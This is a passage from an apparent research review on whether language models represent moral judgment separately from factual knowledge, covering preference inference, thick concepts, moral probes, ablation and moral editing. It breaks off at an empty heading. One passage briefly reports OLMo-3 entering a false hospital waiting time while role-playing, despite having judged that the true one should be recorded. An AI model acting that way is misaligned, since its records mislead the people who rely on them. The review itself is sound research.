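The Jeffrey-Bolker result is about agents with perfectly coherent preferences. People make mistakes, which creates a more serious problem. A cook who makes every soup salty may like it that way, or may prefer it mild and misjudge the amount. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is right, even if we know what the agent would do in every possible situation.

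They split an agent into a *reward function*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the agent's biases and errors. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if the planner, given that reward function, produces the agent's behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. This is true because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

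This may seem like a trick, since we normally reject such contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the agent is enough to reproduce its behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. But a few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into one of these absurd pairs:

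- The cook wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The cook wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and succeeds perfectly.
- The cook wants, at every moment, to avoid what they are doing, and fails perfectly.

All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. We can also take the sensible explanation, whatever it is, and reverse both the reward function and the planner. The cook then wants the opposite of what we thought but acts against that goal. The reversed pair fits just as well and is about equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the cook wants something or wants to avoid it.

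Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record details of human bias, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation would be as simple as the absurd ones, and choosing the simplest explanation still wouldn't single it out. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

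People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are making a mistake all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which we can't have learned from behaviour alone.

Their paper is about people, but the theorem also applies to a language model if all we have is its answers. In Reblitz-Richardson's hospital scenario, OLMo-3 judged that Dana should record the true waiting time, then usually entered the false one when it played Dana. It may have valued honesty and given in to the incentive, or it may have valued the bonus and given the expected answer when asked what was right. We could not tell which from any number of further answers without some assumption about which answers express its values.

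### Words that describe and judge at once

Another argument starts from the words people use to make moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term "thick" to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who used it in 1985 for concepts such as courage and cruelty. "Cruel" is thick because it both condemns an act and partly describes it, whereas "wrong" is thin because it describes almost nothing about the act. If the description and the condemnation are inseparable, knowing which acts are cruel involves evaluation, so a model can't have purely factual knowledge of cruelty.

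John McDowell supports this conclusion by arguing that an outsider to a moral community could not apply its word "lewd" correctly to new cases without grasping what the community finds objectionable. He thinks the cases have nothing in common that the outsider could recognise in neutral terms. If the word combined a neutral description with disapproval, learning the description would be enough to apply it correctly. Williams made a similar argument.

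Hilary Putnam argued that "cruel" can't simply mean "causes deep suffering" with disapproval added. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who leads a gifted young person into debauchery to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that we can't tell which acts are cruel or courageous without making evaluations. But they deny that this makes description and evaluation inseparable, and propose two ways in which a thick concept such as cruelty could consist of a description and thin concepts such as "good".

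In the first, the description is incomplete. Calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good because of some feature of how it shares things out, without specifying which feature. Two people can therefore use the same concept and disagree about what satisfies it, as when one thinks shares should be equal and the other thinks they should depend on merit. An outsider who knows only that the word applies to distributions can't predict how either person will use it.

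In the second, the description itself contains an evaluation. Courage involves accepting harm for something good enough to justify it, so risking your life to keep a nickel from a robber is foolhardy, not courageous. If a woman sacrifices her career for a purely symbolic protest, people who agree about everything that happened may still disagree about whether she was courageous or foolhardy, depending on whether they see value in symbolic acts.

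This also deals with Putnam's examples. If cruelty means causing something bad out of a desire for it or indifference to it, the surgeons were not cruel, because they neither wanted it nor were indifferent to it. Ruining a young person's talent is cruel because losing that talent is bad, even if the person feels no pain.

A defender of McDowell could reply that we work out which goals are good enough for courage by first judging which acts are courageous, so the thin concept depends on the thick one. Elstein and Hurka find it implausible that someone could know a goal is good in the way that matters for courage and benevolence but not know whether it is good in the way that matters for integrity. They call their analyses sketches and claim only to have answered one argument. Their analyses show that McDowell's argument does not establish inseparability, but they don't prove that every thick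 concept can be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts.

Even if McDowell is right, the argument bears less on a model's own verdicts than it might seem to. McDowell allows that the outsider only has to make sense of the community's attitude, not share it. A historian can learn to use "lewd" as the Victorians did without condemning anything they condemned. A model could likewise apply the word correctly from norm knowledge alone. Thick concepts therefore cast more doubt on the line between plain facts and norm knowledge than on the line between knowledge and verdicts.

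Philippa Foot also used thick concepts to attack that second line. A remark that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude, and a rude remark is bad in some way, so a value judgment seems to follow from a fact. The usual objection is that the same reasoning would lead from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd" and then to "this is bad in some way", yet many people accept the first statement and reject the last without contradicting themselves.

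### What evidence from inside a model could settle

Decision theorists know how to remove the freedom in the Jeffrey-Bolker result. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the split between beliefs and values becomes unique if the theory includes an agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely as well as its preferences. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves the related theorem that preferences and comparisons of confidence together determine a single set of probabilities.

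In the patient's case, one reliable probability is enough. If the patient sincerely puts the chance of a good result at 50%, the first description is correct and c is zero. More generally, if one description of an agent gives a proposition probability P and value V, and the agent's actual probability for it is P*, then

c = (P*/P − 1) / V

This works for any proposition to which the agent isn't indifferent.

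A language model can state probabilities, and a probe may be able to read them from its hidden states, but the model's choices may depend on different probabilities. Researchers could test this by calculating c separately from several propositions. If the values agree, the stated probabilities fit the model's preferences, but if they vary widely, the model is probably choosing on some other basis. The test would be approximate at best, because the theory requires coherent preferences among endlessly divisible propositions, which no model or person has.

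Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves out evidence about how an agent produces its behaviour, which researchers can collect from a language model. Liga and colleagues found ten attention heads in each model whose removal weakened judgments about theft, manners and careless reasoning together. We would expect this if the model reuses one evaluation in many answers, and it counts against the proposal that a model has no values, only a separate habit for each prompt.

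Evidence of this kind can rule out many of the absurd explanations, but it can't replace every assumption. Suppose a network represents how bad each option is and chooses the one with the lowest score. We could also describe the same network as wanting bad things and always failing to get them. To prefer the first description, we have to assume that an agent mostly pursues what it values. This is a much weaker assumption than we would need with only the model's answers, but even with it we can't tell whether OLMo-3's false entry was a lapse from its values or an expression of them.

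Experiments could also test whether a model applies a thick concept in two steps, first working out what happened and then evaluating it. The symbolic protest would be a good case. Researchers could steer a model to place more or less value on symbolic acts, then ask whether the woman was courageous or foolhardy, what she did, what she lost by it and whether anything changed as a result. If steering changed only the choice between "courageous" and "foolhardy", the model's evaluation would be separable from its factual judgments, as Elstein and Hurka's account suggests. If the factual answers changed too, the two would be entangled at the point where the model was steered.

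McDowell's outsider suggests a harder test. Researchers could remove the directions that distinguish good from bad in a model's hidden states, train a new probe to recognise cruelty from what is left, and test it on kinds of cruelty it wasn't trained on. If the probe succeeded, that would suggest that cruel acts do share something that doesn't depend on evaluation. A failure would be hard to interpret, because removing those directions might also remove factual information about pain and motive.

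Neither experiment could settle what "cruel" means. A model might use two steps to compute whether an act is cruel even if McDowell is right that nobody can define the word in two parts. But how the model computes this matters more than the definition to someone who wants to change its moral judgments without damaging its knowledge.

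## Do probes and features detect morality or something that accompanies it?

A probe for moral content succeeds if it separates the moral sentences in a dataset from the others, or the approved acts from the condemned ones. But those sentences usually differ in other ways, such as wording, emotional tone or the question that follows them. If "moral" directions and features track these other differences, the view that moral content has its own place in the model loses much of its evidence. The view that moral understanding is ordinary knowledge would also lose support, because its claim that base models already have this understanding relies on probes too.

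### Five ethical theories in one benchmark

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent different ethical theories separately or reduce them to one scale of good and bad. The ETHICS benchmark has a part for each of five approaches: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue (character), justice (fairness) and commonsense morality. The team trained separate probes for each part at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probes reached about 95% accuracy and the utilitarianism probes reached 84%.

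Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four parts. They reasoned that if all the probes had detected the same scale of good and bad, each should work about equally well on every part. About two thirds of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue items, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of the justice items, which is close to guessing. They conclude that the model has several overlapping ethical subspaces rather than a single dimension.

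This conclusion is too strong, because the five parts involve different questions. In the virtue prompts, the model must judge whether a behaviour reflects a given trait. If someone abandons a friend in danger and the trait is "cowardly", the right answer is yes, but it expresses no approval. The utilitarianism prompts present two scenarios in random order, and the right answer is the position of the more pleasant one. Even a probe that perfectly measured good and bad would fail on both. This could also explain why the virtue probes differed from the rest in Mistral-7B and in both Qwen models. The failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is harder to explain this way, since answering yes to either "Is this morally acceptable?" or "Is this scenario just?" expresses approval.

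The probes also remained confident when they failed to transfer, with an average gap of more than 0.4 between their confidence and their accuracy. A probe that is 95% confident but right only 51% of the time, for example, has a gap of 0.44. Xu and colleagues infer that the theories share features, and warn that training a model to be fairer might damage its handling of duties.

A simpler explanation for the probe's confidence is that the new prompt template may have shifted all the hidden states at once. A linear probe computes w·h + b from the hidden state h, and its confidence depends only on how far the result is from zero. If the shift lies partly along w, the probe can become confident whether or not the two sets of prompts have anything ethical in common.

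### Probe conflict and unstable answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers are less stable when its probes disagree. Let p be the probability that the deontology probe assigns to a positive label, and q the probability from the utilitarianism probe. The conflict score is

|p − q| × the smaller of 2|p − 0.5| and 2|q − 0.5|

The score is high only when both probes are confident and they disagree. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.64, while 0.9 and 0.45 give only 0.045. The team had each model answer the same scenarios ten times, sampling words with a lot of randomness, and measured how much its choices varied.

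| Model | Correlation between conflict and varying answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

This warning sign would be useful to an auditor because computing it takes only one pass through the model. But the correlations are modest, and squaring them shows that conflict accounts for 8 to 13% of the variance in stability. The Mistral and Llama figures also come from just 62 of the 200 sampled scenarios. The team says it dropped scenarios without a clear choice, but it also reports that fewer than 5% of responses lacked one.

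A more basic problem is that a scenario could be difficult for both the probes and the model, which would produce the correlation without any conflict between theories. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty. The probes' disagreement may not even be about ethics, since the utilitarianism probe learned to detect the position of the more pleasant scenario.

Two later checks by the same team are the most informative part of the study. In the first, they reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. The team reports a "low correlation" between the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions. They give no figure, so we don't know how much the predictions depend on wording. But a probe for ethical content should make nearly the same prediction for both versions, so any correlation fairly called low is a serious failure. In the second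 check, steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred answer "A" or answer "B" but did not make its moral answers more accurate. We would expect this result if the probes had partly learned the format of the task.

Xu and colleagues still consider the uneven transfer informative, because probes that had learned generic surface cues would transfer evenly. However, each part of the benchmark has its own template, so probes that had learned template-specific cues would also transfer unevenly.

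### Swapping one word

Liga and colleagues tested how much a single word can affect feature activation. They searched SAEs for features whose activation changed more between the better and worse versions of moral pairs than between those of neutral pairs. In an SAE for layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, they found 91 such features. The moral prompts all ended in "is morally", and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically", so the team swapped the last words. The table gives the average activation of the 91 features.

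| Prompts | Ending in "morally" | Ending in a neutral word such as "typically" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

These features are 150 times as active on the original moral prompts as on the nonmoral ones (0.150 versus 0.001), but most of that difference comes from the word "morally". Replacing the word removes 95% of their activation on moral prompts, and adding it to a sentence about the weather or a building brings their activation to 64% of the moral level. When both kinds of prompt end in "morally", the features are still about one and a half times as active on the moral ones, so the content does make some difference.

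The moral prompts and the prompts about other norms had both ended in "is morally". The swap also showed that this shared ending was enough to explain why many more features had distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones than from prompts about other norms. Most of those features had seemed to respond to norms in general.

Liga and colleagues repeated the test with their new pairs in 14 SAEs from seven models. When the prompt ended in "morally", phrases about things like harvests activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. The features were about half as active when the last word was "socially", and almost inactive when the prompt began with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is". They therefore mostly detect a moral word at the position where the researchers measure activation.

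When the team selected features by comparing moral prompts with prompts about other norms, all ending in "is morally", the results depended much more on content. In 11 of the 14 SAEs, these features were only 9 to 40% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. On the original pairs, the median SAE captured only about 4% of the difference between the hidden states for the better and worse versions. The scarcity of moral features in these SAEs is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves have none.

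### What a neuron's label can establish

Researchers often use another language model to label neurons and features, because there are far too many for people to inspect. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used such labels to study Llama's activity on 54 moral prompts, including 31 variants of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five.

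The labels came from Transluce, a platform that describes neurons automatically. It collects the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, has a language model propose descriptions, and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity. Dasdan and colleagues counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description included a word from a list such as "moral", "harm", "safety" or "values".

By this rule, about 5% of the neurons listed for each prompt were ethics-related. The most active of these typically ranked third in activity in the trolley variants, compared with ninth in the other prompts. But the team ran no prompts unrelated to morality, so we can't tell whether such prompts would give a figure lower than 5%.

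The word list also mislabels some neurons. The team had to exclude 88 whose descriptions used a listed word in another sense, such as "justice" in "criminal justice system". Even one label can change the results considerably. A neuron described as responding to ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism was among the ten most active in all 31 trolley variants. Without its ethics label, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron typically falls from third place to sixth or seventh, and ethics-related neurons are about twice as common in the top ten as in the full list, instead of four times.

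Some of the most active neurons match the prompt's vocabulary. Among neurons without an ethics label, one whose description mentions pulling a lever was in the five most active for 7 of the 16 prompts that kept the lever and changed the people, but for only 1 of the 15 that changed the mechanism. Moral vocabulary did not reliably activate matching neurons. When the model had to rank the five moral foundations, the most active ethics-related neuron ranked 78th. The data also combine activity on the prompt with activity on the model's reply, so a neuron may be responding to the moral argument the model wrote rather than to the dilemma in the prompt.

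A label summarizes the texts that activate a neuron and can help researchers choose which neurons to test. It doesn't establish that the neuron affects the model's verdict, and a neuron without an ethics label may still affect it. For example, if a man is deciding whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, a neuron labeled "medical" could carry the information a good judgment requires. Dasdan and colleagues make this point and leave causation to studies that intervene on the neurons.

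### Emotional tone

Emotional tone also accompanies moral content, though less obviously than wording does, and it can affect a model's verdict. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding pride or fear to a description of a moral situation moved models' acceptability ratings in opposite directions. Smaller models shifted more, and human raters showed no such systematic shifts. The pleasantness of the emotion can't fully explain the effect, because adding remorse made conduct more acceptable to the models and adding relief made it less acceptable.

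A probe that tracks emotional tone may therefore be detecting something the model uses to judge conduct. But if the probe responds the same way to a flat tyre, which involves no wrongdoing, it would be wrong to call what it detects a representation of morality.

### Probes for truth have similar trouble

Researchers looking for factual truth inside models face many of the same difficulties. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish true from false statements in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it got negated sentences backwards, labelling "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. It may have detected only whether a city and a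 country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of sentence well.

Harder statements caused probes to fail at later layers too. Poulis and colleagues measured how often a probe scores a true statement above a false one, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained directly on five cities scored 0.82, so the information was present, but in a form the first probe could not detect. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

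The truth direction for simple facts also depended on the prompt. When the prompt began with a question about whether the statement was correct, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. But some probes transferred surprisingly well. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities.

A moral probe's failure to transfer is therefore not good evidence that morality is unusually fragmented inside the model. The results also make it harder to measure how far moral judgment is from factual knowledge. The angle between a moral direction and a truth direction could change with the layer, the difficulty of the facts and the wording of the prompt, so a single figure would mean little.

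Researchers who study truth have the advantage that adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth without changing the other words, and nobody disputes the new label. No equivalent word reverses a moral verdict, and an edit that does so often also makes the wording more or less pleasant.

### The controls a probe study needs

A convincing study should use the same question, sentence pattern and answer format for its moral and comparison items. Otherwise, a probe can succeed by detecting a word such as "morally". Some of the comparison items should involve other norms, such as manners or prudence, because a probe trained only against neutral sentences may detect any judgment of conduct. Of the seven earlier studies of moral components that Liga and colleagues review, only *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* makes such a comparison, using scenarios about social convention.

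Moral and comparison items should also match in valence. One way is to give the comparison items a better and a worse version too. Liga and colleagues also wrote 73 pairs that differ only in a word that is itself neutral in tone, such as "with" or "without".

Finally, researchers should select a probe, layer or feature on one set of items and test it on another. Any two sets of sentences differ in some way, so a large enough search will always find something that distinguishes them. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, 210 of the 512 attention heads had a significantly larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, but the search for specialised heads later found none that stood out. The rewording test by Xu and colleagues shows that new items from the same template are not different enough from the first set.

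| Study | Same frame | Other norms | Matched valence | Separate test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues, new pairs | Yes | Yes, four kinds | Mostly: all pairs contrast better with worse | Yes |
| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | Mostly | Yes, convention | Checked with a program that scores words | Partly: the test posts also determined the layer |
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | Yes | No | No | Yes, but only 16 sentences per probe |
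| Xu and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly: the same templates |
| Dasdan and colleagues | Only among the trolley variants | No | No | No |

Another useful design varies two properties independently. Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence* combines each style of moral question (about rules or about consequences) with each verdict (permissive or prohibitive), and uses a separate test set. A probe for the style of reasoning therefore can't succeed just by detecting approval.

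A result by Liga and colleagues nearly meets all four requirements. They trained a classifier on the hidden states for their main pairs, then applied it without further training to 23 sets of "twins" like the earlier seatbelt cases, which differ only in who is at risk. The classifier picked out the moral twin, in which others are at risk, 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It may have relied on the mention of another person, although danger to someone else is a large part of what makes the case moral. This is the best evidence so far that a model's hidden states contain information about morality itself, but the classifier detects whether a matter is moral, not whether the conduct is right.

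## Can moral information be removed or edited while other knowledge survives?

If moral judgment is separate from knowledge in practice, researchers should be able to remove or rewrite a model's moral evaluations without damaging its knowledge. They have tried this by ablating directions and neurons while the model runs, and by changing its weights.

### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

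Among the ablation studies, the one by Cho and colleagues comes closest to a proper test, because it also checks ratings that have nothing to do with morality. The team started from a fault in how models rate sentences. They wrote sentences about 17 actions (seven good, seven bad and three neutral), with four versions of each in progressively worse grammar. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" ends up as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". A second set keeps the grammar intact and adds an object irrelevant to the action. The price of the object varies, so the nurse in the kidney sentence wears a $25 Casio in one version and a Patek Philippe in another. Each set has 68 sentences, and moral quality varies independently of grammar in the first and of price in the second.

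People judge morality and grammar separately. One group of 67 native English speakers rated a set of sentences for morality, and another group of 67 rated the same sentences for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to +10. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05. When Qwen2.5-7B gave both kinds of rating, the correlation was 0.46. It gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, although the sentence has no mistakes. A sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages got 9.29 for grammar, despite the missing "s".

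The table shows the same fault in other models. The last column uses the logarithm of the retail price.

| Model | Its grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Its price ratings and its own moral ratings | Its price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
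| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5-7B gives a lower grammar rating when a sentence describes a wicked deed, but bad grammar doesn't make it rate a deed as more wicked. Its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and at only 0.06 with grammar. Neither grammar nor price had a noticeable effect on the moral ratings of any chat model in the study.

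Large closed models generally show little of the problem. But the leak into grammar doesn't seem to depend on whether a model is open or closed, although Cho and colleagues describe it as largely a feature of open models. In their data, the closed GPT-3.5 has the worst grammar result, while the open GPT-OSS models have almost no leak. The number of parameters doesn't explain the differences either (correlations of 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Newer models may simply have learned to answer the question they are asked. That wouldn't prove that their internal representations separate moral value from other kinds any better, and embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into vectors, still mix them.

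One possible explanation is that the models mark down anything unusual, since wicked acts and bad grammar are both rare in text. But when the team matched sentences across the levels of grammar for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, Qwen2.5-7B's moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the effect. All the scales run from −10 to +10, and a negative number naturally expresses disapproval. The price prompt asks the model to "rate the sentence" by the value of the goods in it, which a small model could misread as a request to rate the deed.

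The overlap also appears in the hidden states. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between morality and price changed sign across layers, from 0.37 at layer 9 to −0.80 at layer 17, so a single figure for their overlap would be misleading. Base models showed the overlap too, so instruction tuning didn't create it.

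The team then ablated the morality direction, one layer at a time, while the models gave their ratings. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between its moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also improved, though the effect varied between layers. Ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather showed no consistent change.

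The price result is the most informative about knowledge. A price measures worth, but a Casio's shop price is also a fact. If the ratings became more accurate when the team interfered with the morality direction, the model must have had information about prices that its answers didn't reflect. The moral tone of the sentence made that information harder for the model to use but had not replaced it.

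### What double ablation does

However, all the results above come from "double ablation", described in the first section, which reverses the moral component of the hidden state instead of deleting it. A rescue that used to score as good along the morality direction now scores as equally bad, and the reverse happens for an atrocity. This removes no information, since a probe could recover all of it by flipping the sign of the direction.

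This changes what the improvement in price ratings means. Suppose a good deed adds four points to a model's price rating, two through the morality direction at the ablated layer and two by other routes. Standard ablation would leave a distortion of two points. Double ablation would turn the first two points into −2, cancelling the other two. But if all four points had passed through the direction, double ablation would have turned them into −4, and the ratings would have been as inaccurate as before, now in favour of the villains. In general, if the total distortion is a and the part that passes through the direction is b, standard ablation leaves a − b and double ablation leaves a − 2b.

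On this simple linear account, double ablation helps only when some, but not all, of the leak passes through the direction. The ratings improved because one error offset another. Getting a model to judge prices without moral interference would require tuning the size of the correction, and the right size for watches might be wrong for grammar.

The moral ratings support the same conclusion. Reversing this direction lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.68. If the model's verdicts had depended entirely on the direction, the correlation should have fallen to about −0.92, so most of the moral information reached the answer another way. That information may lie along other directions, or later layers may restore it, since each ablation affected only one layer. The morality direction also came from extreme examples. The bad sentences involve nuclear devices, nanobots and engineered viruses, while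 several of the good ones involve rescuing or sheltering somebody in person. The direction may therefore miss much of what matters in judging less extreme cases, such as a rumour about a neighbour.

The control ratings were also an easy test. A request to rate an animal's size has almost no moral content, so reversing the moral component should change little even in a model that thoroughly mixes moral and factual representations. Preserving facts that appear alongside moral content, such as the size of a dog in a sentence about somebody beating it, would be harder. Only the price ratings in the study test this, so their success is better evidence of separation than the success of the three controls.

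The study provides part of one half of a double dissociation, because one intervention weakened moral ratings but spared three kinds of factual rating. The other half would require showing that reversing a direction for something like animal size spoils size ratings but not moral ratings. Cho and colleagues built directions only for morality, grammar and price, and reversing the price direction had no consistent effect even on price ratings.

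### Moral neurons

*Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a preliminary account published in 2025, describes a search for individual "moral neurons" using pairs of opposed statements. For example, one statement might call helping homeless people a duty, and the other might call homelessness their own problem. A neuron counted as moral if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of the pairs and the average difference in activity exceeded a small threshold.

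With 100 pairs, a neuron that responded at random would have about a 3% chance of responding more strongly to the moral statement in at least 60 of them. A model with 400,000 neurons would therefore have more than 10,000 such neurons by chance. The threshold for the size of the difference would exclude some of them, but a search like this needs a second set of pairs to confirm the results.

The team then set the activity of the selected neurons to zero. In some models, zeroing the "care" neurons made replies to moral prompts less empathetic and more neutral, and increasing their activity sometimes had the opposite effect. The team measured the changes with a probe trained to distinguish moral text from neutral text. A reply could score lower on this probe because it used fewer moral words, even if the model's verdict was the same. The account includes no effect sizes or comparison with randomly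 chosen neurons.

The paper also reports that some "sanctity" neurons responded to punctuation and sentence structure, and that strongly ablating them made the text less coherent. This is evidence against a clean separation, at least for these neurons, because ablation meant to impair moral judgment also impaired the model's writing.

Liga and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of this experiment. They selected neurons using only phrases about manners, prudence and other non-moral norms, then disabled them. When the prompt included "morally", this weakened moral and non-moral judgments together in ten of the 14 models, and moral preferences still fell by up to 20%. In eight of those ten models, preferences about things such as harvests weakened too. So neurons that affect moral verdicts are fairly easy to find, but disabling them also damages other evaluations. Neither study tested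 the effect on factual knowledge.

### Sixty-four experts

Some models have built-in divisions that could in principle make moral content easier to remove. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The open model OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. If only a few experts handled moral content, an engineer could delete or retrain those and leave the others alone.

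In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe on the output of every expert in every layer to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 were right more than 75% of the time. At layer 14, where average accuracy was highest at 93.0%, even the least accurate probe reached 84.4%. The router hardly distinguished between the two kinds of sentence, since the probability of choosing a given expert never differed by more than 1.8 percentage points. The experts didn't specialise earlier in training either, from the first available checkpoint to almost the last.

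This rules out the simplest plan, because no small group of experts holds all the moral content. It is weaker evidence that every expert contributes to moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson fed all 64 experts the same averaged hidden state, including those the router would not have selected. That hidden state already contained the moral information, so an expert could pass it on without adding any. A better test would disable a few experts at a time and measure how the model's verdicts change.

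The study also found that random noise easily obscures moral content in OLMoE. The probes failed at a noise level 4.2 times lower than in an ordinary model of similar active size. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to how OLMoE combines its experts' outputs, which makes the joint output of the experts chosen by the router about 74 times smaller than that of an ordinary feed-forward block. The same noise would presumably obscure facts just as easily. Because the probes tested only whether a sentence was moral, we can't tell from either result whether the experts treat right and wrong differently from other knowledge, such as geography.

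### Rewriting single judgments

Ablation lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it, while *model editing* aims for a lasting change, usually to a single fact. In the standard example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A popular method called ROME finds the layer that recalls the fact and makes one small, calculated change to its weights.

Ripa and Davies (2026) applied this idea to moral judgments in *CounterMoral*. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 templates, each with an action, a verb, the usual judgment and an unusual replacement. For example, the edited model should complete "cheating on an exam demonstrates" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The templates draw on four ethical approaches, based on duties, consequences, virtues and caring relationships.

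Most of the experiments used GPT2-XL, a 2019 model. The table gives the average success of five methods on the 1,200 more specific actions. The last two columns show how well an edit carried over when the team reworded the action or the verb.

| Method | How it works | Same prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Retrains one layer | 63% | 16% | 18% |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 100% | 86% | 93% |
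| ROME | Makes one calculated change to a layer | 100% | 27% | 79% |
| SERAC | Diverts matching prompts to a second model | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| IKE | Puts examples of the edit in the prompt | 100% | 81% | 57% |

Edits made with ROME can be narrow. The edited model always called cheating on an exam creative, but when the prompt described the same conduct in other words, the edit carried over only about a quarter of the time. Ripa and Davies attribute this to the method, which ties the change to the last word of the action phrase. The model had learned a new continuation for a phrase, but the edit probably hadn't changed how it judges cheating in general.

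LoRA may have done better simply because it trains more weights. Ripa and Davies suggest another explanation, that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through the weights than factual knowledge is. Their comparison doesn't support this, because they didn't run the five methods on facts under the same conditions. A factual edit tied to the words "Eiffel Tower" could also fail if someone asked about "the iron tower beside the Seine".

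It is also unclear how many of the edits change a moral judgment. One edit replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity" as a description of cheating. The new word is kinder, but a model could consistently hold that cheating is both creative and wrong. Another edit changes what funding wildlife conservation protects from "biodiversity" to "tourism". Both answers can be true, and neither is a judgment about whether the funding is right. A verdict such as "wrong" or "acceptable" would have been a clearer target for the edits.

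To look for side effects, the team tested each edit on ten similar prompts where the old judgment should still apply. The average change in that judgment's probability was at most 0.0027 for any method. This suggests the edits had little effect on the exact words tested, but a word that had a tiny probability before the edit could disappear without changing the average much. SERAC's average change was zero, as expected, because it leaves the original model untouched and only redirects some prompts.

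Ripa and Davies hope that editing can change moral judgments without affecting other areas of knowledge, but they tested no general knowledge and acknowledge that their check for side effects is limited. The most informative questions would have been whether schools forbid cheating on exams, whether most teachers would call it dishonest, and whether students caught doing it may fail. If the edited model still answered yes to all three, the edit would have changed its judgment and left its knowledge of norms intact. If it instead answered that teachers admire cheating for its creativity, the edit would have changed its knowledge of people. CounterMoral's scores would be the same in both cases.

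### One edit, many judgments

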